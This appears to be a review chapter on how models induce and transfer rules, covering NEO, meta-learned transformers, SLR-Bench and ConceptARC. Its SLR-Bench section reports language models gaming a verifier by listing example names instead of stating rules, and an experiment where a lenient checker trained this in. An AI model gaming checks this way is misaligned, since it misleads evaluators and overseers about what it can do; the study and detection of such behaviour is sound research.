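Before a model can apply an induced rule to a new input, it needs something to carry the rule. The choice of carrier largely determines how a model fails the transfer test. Baek and colleagues compared four carriers on GridWorld and arithmetic, and their later benchmark, BabyTheorist, added a fifth:

- One continuous vector. The encoder turns the pair into a short list of numbers, 16 in GridWorld and 4 in arithmetic.
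- One refined vector. The network is the same, but at test time a few optimization steps adjust the vector until it fits the support pair better.
- One codebook symbol. The encoder picks a single entry from a fixed list, which has 36 symbols in GridWorld and 40 in arithmetic.
- A sequence of codebook symbols. This is the Neural Theorizer, NEO, which has 6 symbols in GridWorld and 16 in arithmetic and can use each of them repeatedly.
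- The weights of a network. A plain autoregressive transformer, which writes the output grid one cell at a time, adjusts some of its weights to the support pairs.

Within each domain, the first four start from the same pretrained encoder and decoder for single observations, so they differ mainly in how they represent and apply the rule.

### How NEO builds a rule

NEO has an encoder that turns an observation into a vector called the *state*, a network that chooses symbols, a network that applies them, and a decoder that turns a state back into an observation. For a support pair (x, y), it works as follows:

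```
s₁ = encode(x)
t  = encode(y)                 the target
for k = 1, 2, …, K:
    zₖ   = choose(sₖ, t)       pick a symbol
    sₖ₊₁ = apply(sₖ, zₖ)       carry it out
    ŷₖ   = decode(sₖ₊₁)        draw the result so far
```

Suppose a GridWorld object moves from column 2, row 5 to column 4, row 6. The encoder turns the before and after grids into 32 numbers each. The choosing network uses these to produce a vector, which NEO replaces with the nearest of the six vectors in its codebook, say symbol 4. The applying network combines the current state with symbol 4 into a new state, which the decoder draws as the object in column 3. The choosing network compares this new state with the target and picks symbol 4 again. It then picks symbol 1, which moves the object up, so the induced rule is the sequence 4, 4, 1.

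The symbols mean nothing before training. Symbol 4 comes to mean "right" only if the applying network learns to shift the object right whenever it receives that symbol. As with the baselines, the main training signal is the reconstruction error. NEO adds a penalty on program length and a term that keeps the intermediate states close to those of real observations.

A sequence of four symbols could easily encode the object's final cell, so the size of the code alone would not stop NEO from storing the answer. But the network that applies the symbols receives only the current state and one symbol at a time, without the target, the step number or the rest of the sequence. The same symbol therefore cannot mean "column 4" in the first position and "row 6" in the second. This makes copying the answer harder to learn, although the architecture doesn't rule it out.

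### GridWorld and arithmetic

The table gives exact-match scores at the smallest training share, averaged over three training runs. "Self" means self-explanation, "held-out" means new programs of lengths seen in training, and "longer" means programs longer than any in training.

| Domain | Model | Familiar: self | Familiar: transfer | Held-out: self | Held-out: transfer | Longer: self | Longer: transfer |
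|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | Continuous | 0.975 | 0.001 | 0.431 | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.000 |
| GridWorld | Refined | 0.994 | 0.000 | 0.726 | 0.000 | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| GridWorld | Codebook | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GridWorld | NEO | 0.914 | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.933 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| Arithmetic | Continuous | 0.834 | 0.001 | 0.165 | 0.000 | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Arithmetic | Refined | 0.866 | 0.001 | 0.218 | 0.000 | 0.394 | 0.000 |
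| Arithmetic | Codebook | 0.890 | 0.668 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Arithmetic | NEO | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.357 | 0.345 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

The continuous vector explains its examples but does not transfer. Even on familiar GridWorld programs, it gets fewer queries right than putting the object in a random cell would, which is about 1%. Refining the vector raises the self-explanation score on held-out programs from 0.431 to 0.726, and training on all 24 short programs raises the score on longer ones from 0.053 to 0.673. Transfer stays at zero in both cases, so anyone who measured only self-explanation would wrongly report two improvements.

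The codebook symbol transfers well on familiar GridWorld programs and scores zero on everything else. The codebook baseline has no symbol for a new combination, so it can't even reproduce the support output. A tester can therefore tell from the support pair alone that it has no usable rule, but needs a query to detect the continuous baseline's failure.

In arithmetic, the codebook baseline also loses accuracy on familiar programs, from 0.890 on the support pair to 0.668 on the query. It has 40 symbols for 18 training rules, so several symbols may stand for roughly the same multiplication, each exact for some numbers and wrong for others. Because the encoder receives the answer, it can pick the symbol that happens to work for the support input. Baek and colleagues did not test this explanation.

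NEO does well on both scores in GridWorld, with transfer scores of 0.933 on held-out programs and 0.845 on longer ones. It does slightly better on held-out programs than on familiar ones, possibly because the held-out programs are a little shorter, averaging 2.2 moves instead of 2.5. Only one of the four moves, "up", occurs alone in training at this share, but NEO has a symbol for each move that reproduces it exactly. Its lead over the baseline does not depend on having a smaller codebook. When NEO had 36 symbols, enough to give every training program its own, its transfer scores rose to 0.976 and 0.930.

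### Why long multiplications are harder than long walks

NEO's transfer score on longer arithmetic programs is only 0.038, and training on a larger share of the short programs does not raise it. The score is 0.019 at the middle share and 0.023 when training includes every short program. But transfer to held-out programs of familiar length improves from 0.345 at the smallest share to 0.573 at the middle share.

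In GridWorld, the direction to the target is obvious at any distance, and the choosing network can correct a wrong move by moving back. The researchers allowed up to ten steps for programs of at most eight moves, which leaves time for such corrections. In arithmetic, one of the test pairs is 73 → 273,750, which takes six multiplications (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 3,750). The choosing network has to find a factor of 3,750 from the digits of 73 and 273,750. If it picks ×7, no later multiplication can repair the mistake, and the six-step limit leaves no spare step in a six-step program anyway. The applying network also has to get every digit right in each multiplication.

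NEO seems to fail on longer programs because it chooses the wrong symbols rather than because it executes them incorrectly. When it samples many sequences and keeps one that reproduces the support pair, its transfer score on these programs rises from 0.038 to 0.524 without further training.

NEO also does well partly because its rules have the same form as the hidden programs, which are sequences of a few operations from a short list. NEO has to learn the operations but is given this form. Both domains have only four primitives, and each primitive always has the same effect, without noise. Rules written as sequences of symbols might do much worse where changes are gradual or partly random, or where part of the scene is out of view. Baek and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, and their research group designed NEO, the baselines and both benchmarks.

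### Results on BabyTheorist

BabyTheorist is considerably harder. With the pass mark at 80%, no trained baseline passed the second of the eight levels. NEO passed the first level in the two modes with one object per scene, apparently in two of its three training runs. The other trained baselines and the language models failed the first level in every mode.

The models use a task's support pairs differently. The continuous baseline, the codebook baseline and NEO infer one candidate rule from each pair, run every candidate on all the support inputs, and keep the one that gets the most outputs right. The refined baseline averages the vectors from all pairs, then optimizes the average to fit those pairs. The transformer trains on the pairs. Baek and colleagues therefore caution that the comparison reflects the inference procedure as well as the form of the rule.

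The table gives first-level results as percentages averaged over three runs. "Supports" is the share of tasks in which every support output is correct, and "query" is the share in which the query output is correct.

| Model | One object: supports | One object: query | Two objects: supports | Two objects: query | Three objects: supports | Three objects: query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 21.93 | 16.66 | 10.64 | 10.45 | 4.35 | 5.57 |
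| Refined | 23.84 | 16.97 | 11.24 | 10.06 | 4.95 | 5.48 |
| Codebook | 50.19 | 54.48 | 10.87 | 16.10 | 4.98 | 8.47 |
| NEO | 87.01 | 85.81 | 39.07 | 36.66 | 21.16 | 22.55 |
| Transformer | 99.95 | 7.32 | 99.99 | 7.78 | 99.92 | 9.29 |

The transformer has the best support score and, with one object, the worst query score. In training, it learns to write the output grid from the input grid alone. Since the input doesn't determine which hidden program will be applied, it can learn only which outputs are likely. To induce a rule at test time, the researchers attach small sets of extra weights, called LoRA adapters, and train them on the support pairs for 400 steps. The trained adapters serve as the rule. The researchers freeze them, run the query, and discard them before the next task.

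With the published settings, the adapters contain more than 200,000 adjustable numbers, while five support outputs have only 1,125 cells in total, so the adapters can easily store the outputs. On tasks with a one-step program, the transformer fits all supports in 99.95% of cases but gets only 13.1% of queries right. Picking one of the eight primitives at random and applying it perfectly would score about 12.5%. The result concerns this way of adapting a transformer, which was never trained to infer a rule from several examples.

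Query accuracy is higher than support accuracy in several places in the table, because support accuracy requires two to five complete grids to be right, while query accuracy requires only one. In tasks with two objects, for example, the codebook baseline got the query right in 16.1% of cases, but in about 65% of those it got at least one support grid wrong.

NEO's lead over the codebook baseline grows with program length. With one object, NEO answers 96.5% of queries for one-step programs and 88.2% for two-step programs, compared with 75.5% and 61.6% for the baseline. The totals imply that on the remaining 2,039 tasks, with three or more steps, NEO answers about 64% and the baseline about 6%. A codebook of 40 symbols is far too small to cover programs of this length, because eight primitives allow up to 512 three-step sequences.

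The researchers' diagnostic program, which is given the true operations and an exact executor, helps show where the difficulty lies. It passed all eight levels of the simplest mode, five levels of the other one-object mode, and three levels with two objects. Before training, its search procedure already solved about 85% of first-level tasks with one object, so the hard part there is discovering the operations. With three objects, the program solved only about 52% of first-level tasks and failed the level, so finding the right sequence of operations and objects is evidently difficult there even with the operations given.

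### What goes wrong

Baek and colleagues sorted some of the wrong answers by what the output looked like. Each error rate covers only the tasks in which that error could occur:

| Error | Tasks counted | Continuous | Codebook | NEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All supports right, query wrong | 2,944 one-step tasks, one object | 23.51% | 8.48% | 2.36% |
| Output shows only one of two steps | 5,017 two-step tasks, one object | 15.05% | 3.70% | 0.55% |
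| Right change, wrong object | 2,177 one-step tasks, two objects | 8.82% | 14.91% | 25.43% |
| Right change, wrong object | 2,117 one-step tasks, three objects | 4.96% | 5.78% | 15.19% |

The one-step tasks with a single object are the simplest in the benchmark, since the model doesn't have to combine steps or choose an object. Published examples of failure include flips about the wrong axis and moves of the wrong distance, but the researchers did not count how often each occurs. Distance is easy to get wrong because BabyTheorist's movement primitives shift an object by its own height or width. For a support object four cells high, "four cells up" and "up by its own height" describe the same move, but if the query object is three cells high, only the second rule is right.

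Refining the continuous vector hardly helps on these tasks. Compared with the starting vector, the refined vector corrected a wrong answer to the query in 3.80% of tasks and made a correct answer wrong in 3.37%. In some of the tasks where the answer became wrong, the supports were correct before refinement and stayed correct throughout. Fitting the supports better therefore does not guarantee a better rule, even when the search starts from a rule that works.

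In two-step tasks, some wrong outputs match one of the steps applied alone, such as a rotation without the flip that should follow. These outputs make up less than a fifth of each model's errors on these tasks, and they don't prove that the model left out a step internally. In a few selected cases, the researchers supplied the true intermediate grids for the support examples and let the model infer a rule for each step. Applying the two rules in sequence gave the right answer. The model could therefore represent both steps, but had not separated them when it received only the input and final output grids.

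Changing the wrong object is the only error that NEO makes more often than the baselines. This is partly because an answer counts as this error only if the model carries out the change perfectly. The continuous baseline often fails to do so, and its answer then counts as a different mistake. NEO makes this error in 25.43% of one-step tasks in which a single object should change, but these make up only about a fifth of all two-object tasks. Across all 10,000 tasks, the error occurs in 5.54%, so eliminating it would raise NEO's accuracy from 36.7% to only 42.2%. Longer programs may involve the same mistake, but the researchers did not count it there.

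Representing each object separately did not clearly improve the continuous baseline. The researchers tested a version that divides the scene into objects and infers a separate vector for each. With two objects it scored 3.2%, compared with 10.5% for the original baseline, and with three it scored 10.7%, compared with 5.6%. Results varied so much between training runs that neither difference is good evidence that one version is better. Even with the objects separated, the model still has to work out which of them the rule applies to.

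Another problem with NEO's executor is that a symbol's effect, which should always be the same, sometimes depends on how NEO reached the current state. In three examples, NEO rotated an object correctly, but the next symbol moved it by 3, 3 and 4 cells instead of 4, 5 and 5. When the researchers decoded the state after the rotation into a picture, encoded that picture again and applied the same symbol, all three moves were correct. The original and re-encoded states therefore corresponded to the same picture but differed inside the network.

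This may be likely to happen after a rotation, because rotating an object swaps its height and width, and the next move depends on the new size. In three other examples, however, encoding the picture again turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so it is not a general remedy. The researchers selected all six cases, so the cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### Networks that practice on groups of examples

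The transformer in BabyTheorist trained only on separate pairs. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt et al., 2026) instead examines networks that practice inferring rules from groups of examples, which is called meta-learning. It starts from a 2023 study in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small transformer this way and presented its high accuracy as evidence that a standard network can combine familiar parts systematically.

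Each training episode has its own invented language. Four words stand for colors, and three function words repeat or rearrange the colors of the words around them. If "dax" means blue, "wif" means green and "kiki" swaps its neighbors, then "dax kiki wif" becomes green, blue. The network receives 14 worked examples and a new phrase, and outputs the colors for that phrase. After training on 100,000 such episodes, it must interpret phrases in new languages without any change to its weights.

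The design differs from the KAIST test in two ways. The network never produces a separate rule that a tester could freeze. Reproducing a support example is also easier than usual, because its answer is still among the 14 examples given to the network, which only has to look it up.

On the standard test, the transformer reproduced every support example and correctly answered 95.2% of 2,000 new queries, compared with 87.8% for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step. But 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of three rule forms that had already occurred in training, with new words and colors, so the test relies more on familiar rules than its use of new languages suggests.

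Willkomm and colleagues then replaced one rule in each language with one whose form never occurs in training, and demonstrated the new rule in the examples as usual. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Supports" covers only the support examples that use the new rule.

| Rule | Transformer: supports | Transformer: queries | LSTM: supports | LSTM: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar form, two arguments | 100 | 95 | 100 | 86 |
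| Function word first, one argument | 91 | 45 | 100 | 30 |
| Function word first, two arguments | 69 | 13 | 100 | 19 |
| Function word last, two arguments | 68 | 15 | 99 | 29 |
| Three arguments | 100 | 34 | 100 | 35 |
| First argument twice, second ignored | 100 | 31 | 100 | 23 |
| Second argument twice, first ignored | 99 | 40 | 100 | 22 |

The transformer answers 13% to 45% of queries correctly on the new forms. In the two conditions with the lowest accuracy, it also gets almost a third of the support examples wrong, even though their answers are in its input, so those scores do not isolate a failure to transfer. The rules with three arguments or an ignored argument are better evidence of that failure, because the transformer reproduces practically all of their support examples but answers only 31% to 40% of the queries correctly.

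Novelty alone is probably not the problem. As a control, the researchers also built 19 rules from left and right sides that had each occurred in training, but never together. The transformer answered 95% of these queries correctly, about as many as for pairings it had seen. It seems to handle new symbols in familiar patterns but fail when the pattern changes. This result doesn't contradict Lake and Baroni, who expected their method to work only on episodes resembling those in training.

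Another test gives one word two colors, for example "dax" for blue and yellow, and shows the word only inside longer phrases. In training, every word had exactly one color. The transformer reproduced all 14 examples in 328 of 1,000 episodes, and the LSTM did so in 450. Given the word alone, both models output a single color in all of these episodes. No consistent set of rules in the language could produce both the examples and that answer.

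The most telling experiment uses only familiar rule forms and lengths. It has two function words, f, which reverses the order of its two arguments, and g, which keeps it. Phrases with several function words can be ambiguous, because the result depends on which part the network works out first. The researchers therefore listed every rule set that the training distribution allows and that fits the 14 examples, and confirmed that all of them give the same answer to each query.

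Take the phrase "a f b g c f d", where the letters stand for words meaning red, blue, green and yellow. In languages where f comes before g in the hidden list of rules, its structure is:

```
g(b, c)             = blue green
f(a, blue green)    = blue green red
f(blue green red, d) = yellow blue green red
```

The transformer reproduced every support example but answered none of these queries correctly. In 80.5% of cases, it gave the answer that would be right if all three function words were f, here yellow, green, blue, red. The researchers also tested the parts separately, asking for the inner phrase "a f b g c" on its own and for the last step with the correct inner result filled in. The transformer got both right in 98.8% of cases. In the mirror-image condition, with f and g exchanged, it got both parts right every time but the whole phrase right in only 2.6% of cases. The LSTM got both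 parts right in only 6.9% and 17.1% of cases in the two conditions, so its failures on whole phrases are weaker evidence about composition.

One of Lake and Baroni's published networks shows the same pattern, so it isn't specific to one training run. All of these transformers are tiny by current standards, with three encoder layers and three decoder layers, and the researchers did not repeat the composition test with larger ones. The network also processes each query separately, so it can't use its own correct answer to the inner phrase when it works on the whole. NEO's executor can use earlier results because it applies each symbol to the result of the one before.

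## Logic rules that list the examples, and the renaming test

Unlike a learned code, a logic rule is readable, and software can run it exactly. But a model can still write the examples' answers into the rule, much as a latent code can copy the output of its own example.

### When a logic rule counts as correct

Inductive logic programming works with three sets of statements: background facts B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, illustrate them with four people. The background facts are that Alice and Bob are Lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. Alice is happy, which is the positive example. The other three are not, which gives three negative examples. One rule H that fits is:

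happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).

It meets the field's two conditions:

- *Completeness*: B and H together entail every example in E⁺.
- *Consistency*: B and H together entail no example in E⁻.

No fact states that Bob doesn't enjoy Lego. Logic programs usually make the *closed-world assumption*, which is that anything that doesn't follow from the facts and rules is false.

This assumption allows a much simpler answer. The statement "happy(alice)." entails the positive example, and since nothing implies that anyone else is happy, it entails none of the negative ones. The same kind of answer works for the two trains in the first section, where train 0 has a red car and travels east and train 1 has a blue car and travels west. "eastbound(train0)." meets both conditions, just like the rule about red cars, but it doesn't mention cars. It would not classify a third train with a red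 car as eastbound, because it applies only to train 0.

Researchers have long recognized that the two conditions are not enough. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994) point out in *Inductive Logic Programming* that an induced rule goes beyond what follows from the evidence, so it needs some other justification. This can come from probability, for example through a preference for rules that compress the examples. A list of the eastbound trains does not compress the examples, because it is just as long. The justification can also come from restrictions on the form of the rule, which Cropper and Dumančić call a *language bias*. A ban on the names of individual objects would exclude "eastbound(train0)."

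A hypothesis can acceptably name an object when its aim is to explain that object alone. In one of Muggleton and De Raedt's examples, explorers report that a creature called Tweety has wings and a beak, and an ornithologist forms the hypothesis "bird(tweety)". A rule about trains, however, has to work for other trains.

### The benchmark and the renaming test

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLR-Bench, a benchmark of train puzzles with 1,000 test tasks in 20 levels. For each task, a program generates a hidden rule, then creates trains and uses the rule to label each one eastbound or westbound until it has equal numbers of both. The tasks grow from 2 trains at level 1 to 32 at level 20, and the hidden rules from one condition to five. Some of the harder rules involve counting, such as "the train has more green cars than yellow cars".

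The model is prompted for the shortest correct rule, in the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body". The paper's checker runs the answer and tests whether it is complete and consistent, rather than comparing it with the hidden rule, because differently worded rules can be equally correct.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues call this an *extensional* check, because it considers only which of the given trains the answer labels as eastbound. In April 2026 they introduced Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, which adds a second check with new names:

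```
1. Run the answer on the original task.
2. Rename every train and car, in the facts and the examples:
       train0 → t1    car0 → c1
       train1 → t2    car1 → c2
   Attributes such as "red" and "short" keep their names.
3. Run the same answer, unchanged, on the renamed task.
4. Flag the answer if it passes step 1 but fails step 3.
```

The rule about red cars passes both times, because c1 is still red. "eastbound(train0)." fails the second time, because the renamed task has no train0 and nothing makes t1 eastbound.

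The extensional check corresponds to the self-explanation score. The *isomorphic* check in step 3 uses the old trains under new names, so it tests only whether the answer depends on names, not whether the rule transfers to new trains. If a rule names no object, the result of step 3 is certain in advance, because what follows logically from a set of facts does not depend on what the objects are called.

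Searching the answer for names would give nearly the same result, but running the answer with the examples renamed is more reliable. The rule "has a red car or is train0" passes if train0 has a red car, because the rule doesn't need the name it mentions.

Helff and colleagues found two kinds of list. In one task, GPT-5-mini simply named ten eastbound trains, from train0 to train9. In another, GPT-5 put the list into the form of a rule, where the semicolon means "or":

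eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1); … ; has_car(T, car10_1).

Each car belongs to only one train, so naming the car identifies the train. The researchers suggest training may have encouraged the model to conceal what it was doing. A simpler explanation is that the benchmark's prompt asks for this form. The researchers also acknowledge that their test can't show whether listing is an explicit strategy in the model's reasoning, and they had no access to the GPT-5 models' reasoning.

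### Which models listed the trains

The study covered 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Ten of them never listed trains, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models. GPT-5-nano did so in 368 of the 1,000 tasks, OLMo-3.1 32B in 13 and GPT-5 in 4. GPT-5-mini had 0 cases at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, Helff and colleagues count 40 cases in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. (Their table gives slightly different totals of 41 and 459, and 83 for GPT-5-mini at high effort.)

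Counting rules that list the examples can reverse a ranking of models. When these lists are counted along with genuine rules, GPT-5-mini at high effort passes the extensional check in 88% of tasks, GPT-5-nano in 84% and GPT-5 in 82%. With the isomorphic check, GPT-5 ranks first with 82%, and GPT-5-nano drops to 47%. In the five hardest levels, GPT-5-nano drops from 77% with the extensional check to 3% with the isomorphic check.

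The scores in *SLR* do not seem to include such lists. GPT-5-nano scores only 2% on the hardest levels, and in the paper's error analysis, answers with a specific train in place of the variable never succeeded. The SLR-Bench dataset now includes programs for both checks, according to *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the test's web page from the same research group, AIML-TUDA.

GPT-5-nano listed trains in 37 tasks in levels 6 to 10 and in 184 in the harder levels 16 to 20, about five times as many. Most of the increase comes from the model failing to find a genuine rule in more tasks. The share of those failures in which it listed trains rose less, from 57% to 76%.

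Helff and colleagues also suggest that models may use extra computation to find shortcuts. The results on AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which the group has extended to more models, are less uniform. The table's last column, calculated from the leaderboard's figures, shows lists as a share of the tasks without a genuine rule.

| Model | Effort | Genuine rules | Lists | Lists as share of the rest |
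|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | Low | 37.8% | 70 | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano | Medium | 47.0% | 368 | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano | High | 51.0% | 325 | 66% |
| GPT-5-mini | Low | 54.8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Medium | 67.8% | 32 | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | High | 79.5% | 83 | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Low | 44.2% | 4 | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Medium | 55.0% | 57 | 13% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | High | 67.5% | 11 | 3% |

More effort always led to more genuine rules, but only GPT-5-mini listed trains more often with each increase in effort. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did so mainly at medium effort.

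The researchers trace the lists to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds that pass. None of the models they classify as trained without RLVR listed any trains, though for OpenAI's models this classification is a presumption. OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B were trained with RLVR and also produced no lists. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had a longer period of RLVR than OLMo-3 32B, produced 13 lists. This fits the explanation, but 13 is a small number.

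Newer models rarely list trains. By July 2026, the leaderboard had 56 entries, counting different effort settings separately. Only nine entries had more than ten rules that listed trains, and all of these were OpenAI models from 2025 except OLMo-3.1. GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 had none, even though GPT-5.4 Mini failed to find a genuine rule in about 340 tasks. The leaderboard had no results for Anthropic's models, and it predates the strongest models of late 2026.

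*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty checkers, notes that RLVR underlies most open reasoning models. If so, RLVR alone can't explain the lists. What a model learns may depend on whether its training included tasks with a checker that accepts such lists.

### Two copies of a model, two checkers

Helff and colleagues tested this by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. The only difference was that one copy was rewarded using the extensional check and the other using the isomorphic check. They tracked both rewards in both runs, on a scale with a maximum of 10.

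In the run with the extensional checker, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The extensional reward then kept rising while the isomorphic one leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. If every answer earned either 10 points or none, that gap would mean 35% of the answers passed only because they named objects. In the run with the isomorphic checker, the gap stayed near zero.

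This is good evidence that training with a lenient checker can lead a model to list examples. It doesn't show that the GPT-5 models learned it this way, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which checkers their training used. The experiment also had only one run per checker. The researchers caution that larger models might behave differently, and that the result may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning because they tested only train puzzles.

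Gupta and Joshi include the result in their survey without repeating the experiment. Across 58 studies, they find that the type of error matters more than how often a checker makes it. Random errors mostly slow training down, because a model can't learn to cause them. By contrast, a list of trains passes the extensional check in every task, so a model that discovers this can keep using it. In an arithmetic experiment they describe, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the error. The outcome in the OLMo run was milder, as the genuine reward stopped improving but did not fall.

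### Lists without names

A list can survive renaming if it describes the trains instead of naming them. Suppose that the hidden rule is "has a long car" and that each of four trains has one car:

- Train 0 has a long red car and travels east.
- Train 1 has a long blue car and travels east.
- Train 2 has a short red car and travels west.
- Train 3 has a short green car and travels west.

The table compares three possible answers. The last column shows each answer's prediction for a new train with a long green car. Under the hidden rule, this train is eastbound.

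| Answer: eastbound if the train … | Original names | New names | New train |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a long car | Passes | Passes | Right |
| is train 0 or train 1 | Passes | Fails | Wrong |
| has a long red car or a long blue car | Passes | Passes | Wrong |

The last answer describes each eastbound train separately. A model can write such a list whenever every eastbound train has a combination of attributes that no westbound train shares. Passing the renaming test is therefore necessary for a good rule but not sufficient, and the "genuine rules" in the evaluation could include such lists.

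Nobody has counted the rules that list the examples, but the error analysis in *SLR* allows a rough estimate of how many there could be. About 20% of the answers in that study had eight or more conditions, and 14% of these solved their task, so just under 3% of all answers were long rules that passed. The benchmark's hidden rules have at most five conditions, not counting those that only link a car to its train. The long rules that passed may include both lists of descriptions and correct rules with unnecessary conditions.

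A short rule is more convincing because there are fewer short rules to choose from. A rule that does no better than guessing gets all 32 trains at level 20 right with a probability of at most 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. As in the version-space bound, we can add up these probabilities over all such rules:

```
P(some useless rule fits all m trains) ≤ |H| / 2^m

m = 32:  below 5% if |H| is under about 215 million
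m = 6:   below 5% if |H| is at most 3
```

With 32 trains, a model choosing from millions of short rules is still unlikely to find a useless one that fits. A list can combine any number of descriptions, so there are far more possible lists than short rules, and the bound does not show that a useless list is unlikely to fit. With only six trains, as at level 6, even a short rule may fit by luck. Models in SLR-Bench are told to give the shortest rule, but the checker does not measure length. A length limit would exclude many of the lists.

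The bound covers only rules that are no better than guessing. A wrong rule that is still right for most trains is much more likely to fit all 32.

### Testing the rule on new trains

Running the answer on trains the model has never seen is a stronger test, and a full transfer test. SLR-Bench makes this easy because the generator keeps the hidden rule and can use it to label as many new trains as the tester wants. A rule that only lists names classifies every new train as not eastbound, so the baseline on a balanced set is 50%.

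In software testing, additional examples can reveal errors that a smaller set misses. HumanEval is a set of programming problems with tests that check whether a model's program gives the right outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded these tests 80-fold, models' scores fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts counted.

In *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs*, Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas already score logic rules on separate examples. A language model writes rules for a set of training examples, and a Prolog interpreter reports which examples the rules get wrong. The model can then revise its rules for up to four rounds. The final score comes from a test set, where a list of the training examples would miss every positive example it does not name.

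A reasonable rule can also fail on new trains. For example, "eastbound if no car is blue" fits the original two trains as well as the rule about red cars does. In its first five levels, SLR-Bench limits this problem by creating each westbound train from a copy of an eastbound one and changing only the attributes that matter for the hidden rule. From level 6, it generates the trains independently, so an unrelated attribute can separate eastbound from westbound trains by chance.

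A rule can therefore fail on new trains even if the model didn't list its examples. If the answer fails after renaming, it depends on names. If it passes the renaming test but fails on new trains, the tester can read the rule to judge whether it lists the examples. "Has a long red car or a long blue car" looks like a list of descriptions, while "no car is blue" looks like a reasonable guess from too few examples.

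## Rules that language models state in words or apply to grids

When a language model both forms a rule and applies it, a mistake in either step can lead to a wrong answer. The model can also get the right answer using an unintended rule.

### Stating a rule and answering a new case

In 2024, Cheng, Yang and colleagues separated inducing a rule from applying it with a method called SolverLearner. The language model writes its rule as a Python function, and an interpreter applies the function to new inputs, so any wrong answer must come from the function. GPT-4 wrote nearly perfect functions for most of their tasks. Models did worse when they had to apply an unusual rule themselves, such as addition in an unfamiliar base.

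In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models five examples of a rule for changing lists of numbers, such as [A, B, C] → [B + C, B + C, C], which turns [3, 4, 7] into [11, 11, 7]. The models had to state the rule in one task and give the output for a new list in another. With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the right rule in 41% of cases and gave the right output in 68%. Claude 3.5 scored 44% and 79%. The researchers concluded that models often get the answer without having found the rule.

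The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because a complete rule is harder to get right than a single answer. A model that wrongly believes the first two numbers become A + C still gives the right output whenever A and B are equal. To check whether answers were simply easier to guess, Li and colleagues falsified one of three examples. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% for stated rules and from 66% to 15% for answers, so the answers depended on the examples about as much as the rules did. This excludes blind guessing, but the model could still have answered from a partly correct rule. The experiment also shows that induction from a few examples is fragile, since one false example out of three leaves only two to infer the rule from.

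In another experiment, which gives better evidence, the researchers used five examples with five numbers each and varied how close they were to the new list. GPT-4o answered 84% of cases correctly when every number in every example was within 1 of its counterpart in the new list, 66% with random examples, and 49% when every number differed by more than 1. A model that had found the rule should do about equally well in all three conditions. When a model answered one case correctly, it could also get over 90% of nearby cases right, but in one setting it got only about half right when cases were drawn from the whole range. Testing a rule on a single query close to the examples can therefore make it look much more general than it is.

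Li and colleagues also tested models on new cases that took a different form from the examples. The examples might be number lists, while the new case was a trading problem in words or the input to a Python function. Models did best when the forms matched, and they did better moving between lists and code than moving to or from the word problems. But the models never stated a rule that the tester could apply to the new case. They also had to work out how the two forms corresponded, for example which traded item stood for the first number, so an error could come from that translation.

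These findings describe models from 2024 or earlier. *InductionBench* (2025) tested models on string transformations from some of the simplest classes of functions in formal language theory. Even the strongest models of early 2025 struggled to infer the transformations. Later studies used newer models and looked more closely at the rules and their uses.

### Right grids from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues sorted by hand the rules that models stated along with their output grids. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, an ARC-style benchmark in which each puzzle is about one simple concept, such as "inside and outside". They used three classes:

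- *Intended* rules capture the concept the designers had in mind.
- *Unintended* rules fit all the demonstrations in some other way.
- *Wrong* rules fail on at least one demonstration.

Sorting the rules takes judgment. When four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on 85% on average.

Many unintended rules used the digits that stand for colors in the text version of the puzzles. The digits are arbitrary labels, but a model can compare and sort them. In one puzzle, the output is the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colors, sort them by number and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. Another puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule removed the two smallest shapes, using the color number to break ties. This rule also fit every demonstration but produced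 a wrong grid.

On average across the 16 concepts, 29.8% of the rules that fit the demonstrations were unintended with text input, and 27.0% with images. The share was highest, 71% with text, for puzzles about which of several overlapping shapes is at the top or bottom of a stack. In one of these, Claude's rule picked the color with the lowest density (its number of cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them). A partly covered shape often has a low density, but so does an uncovered shape with holes in it.

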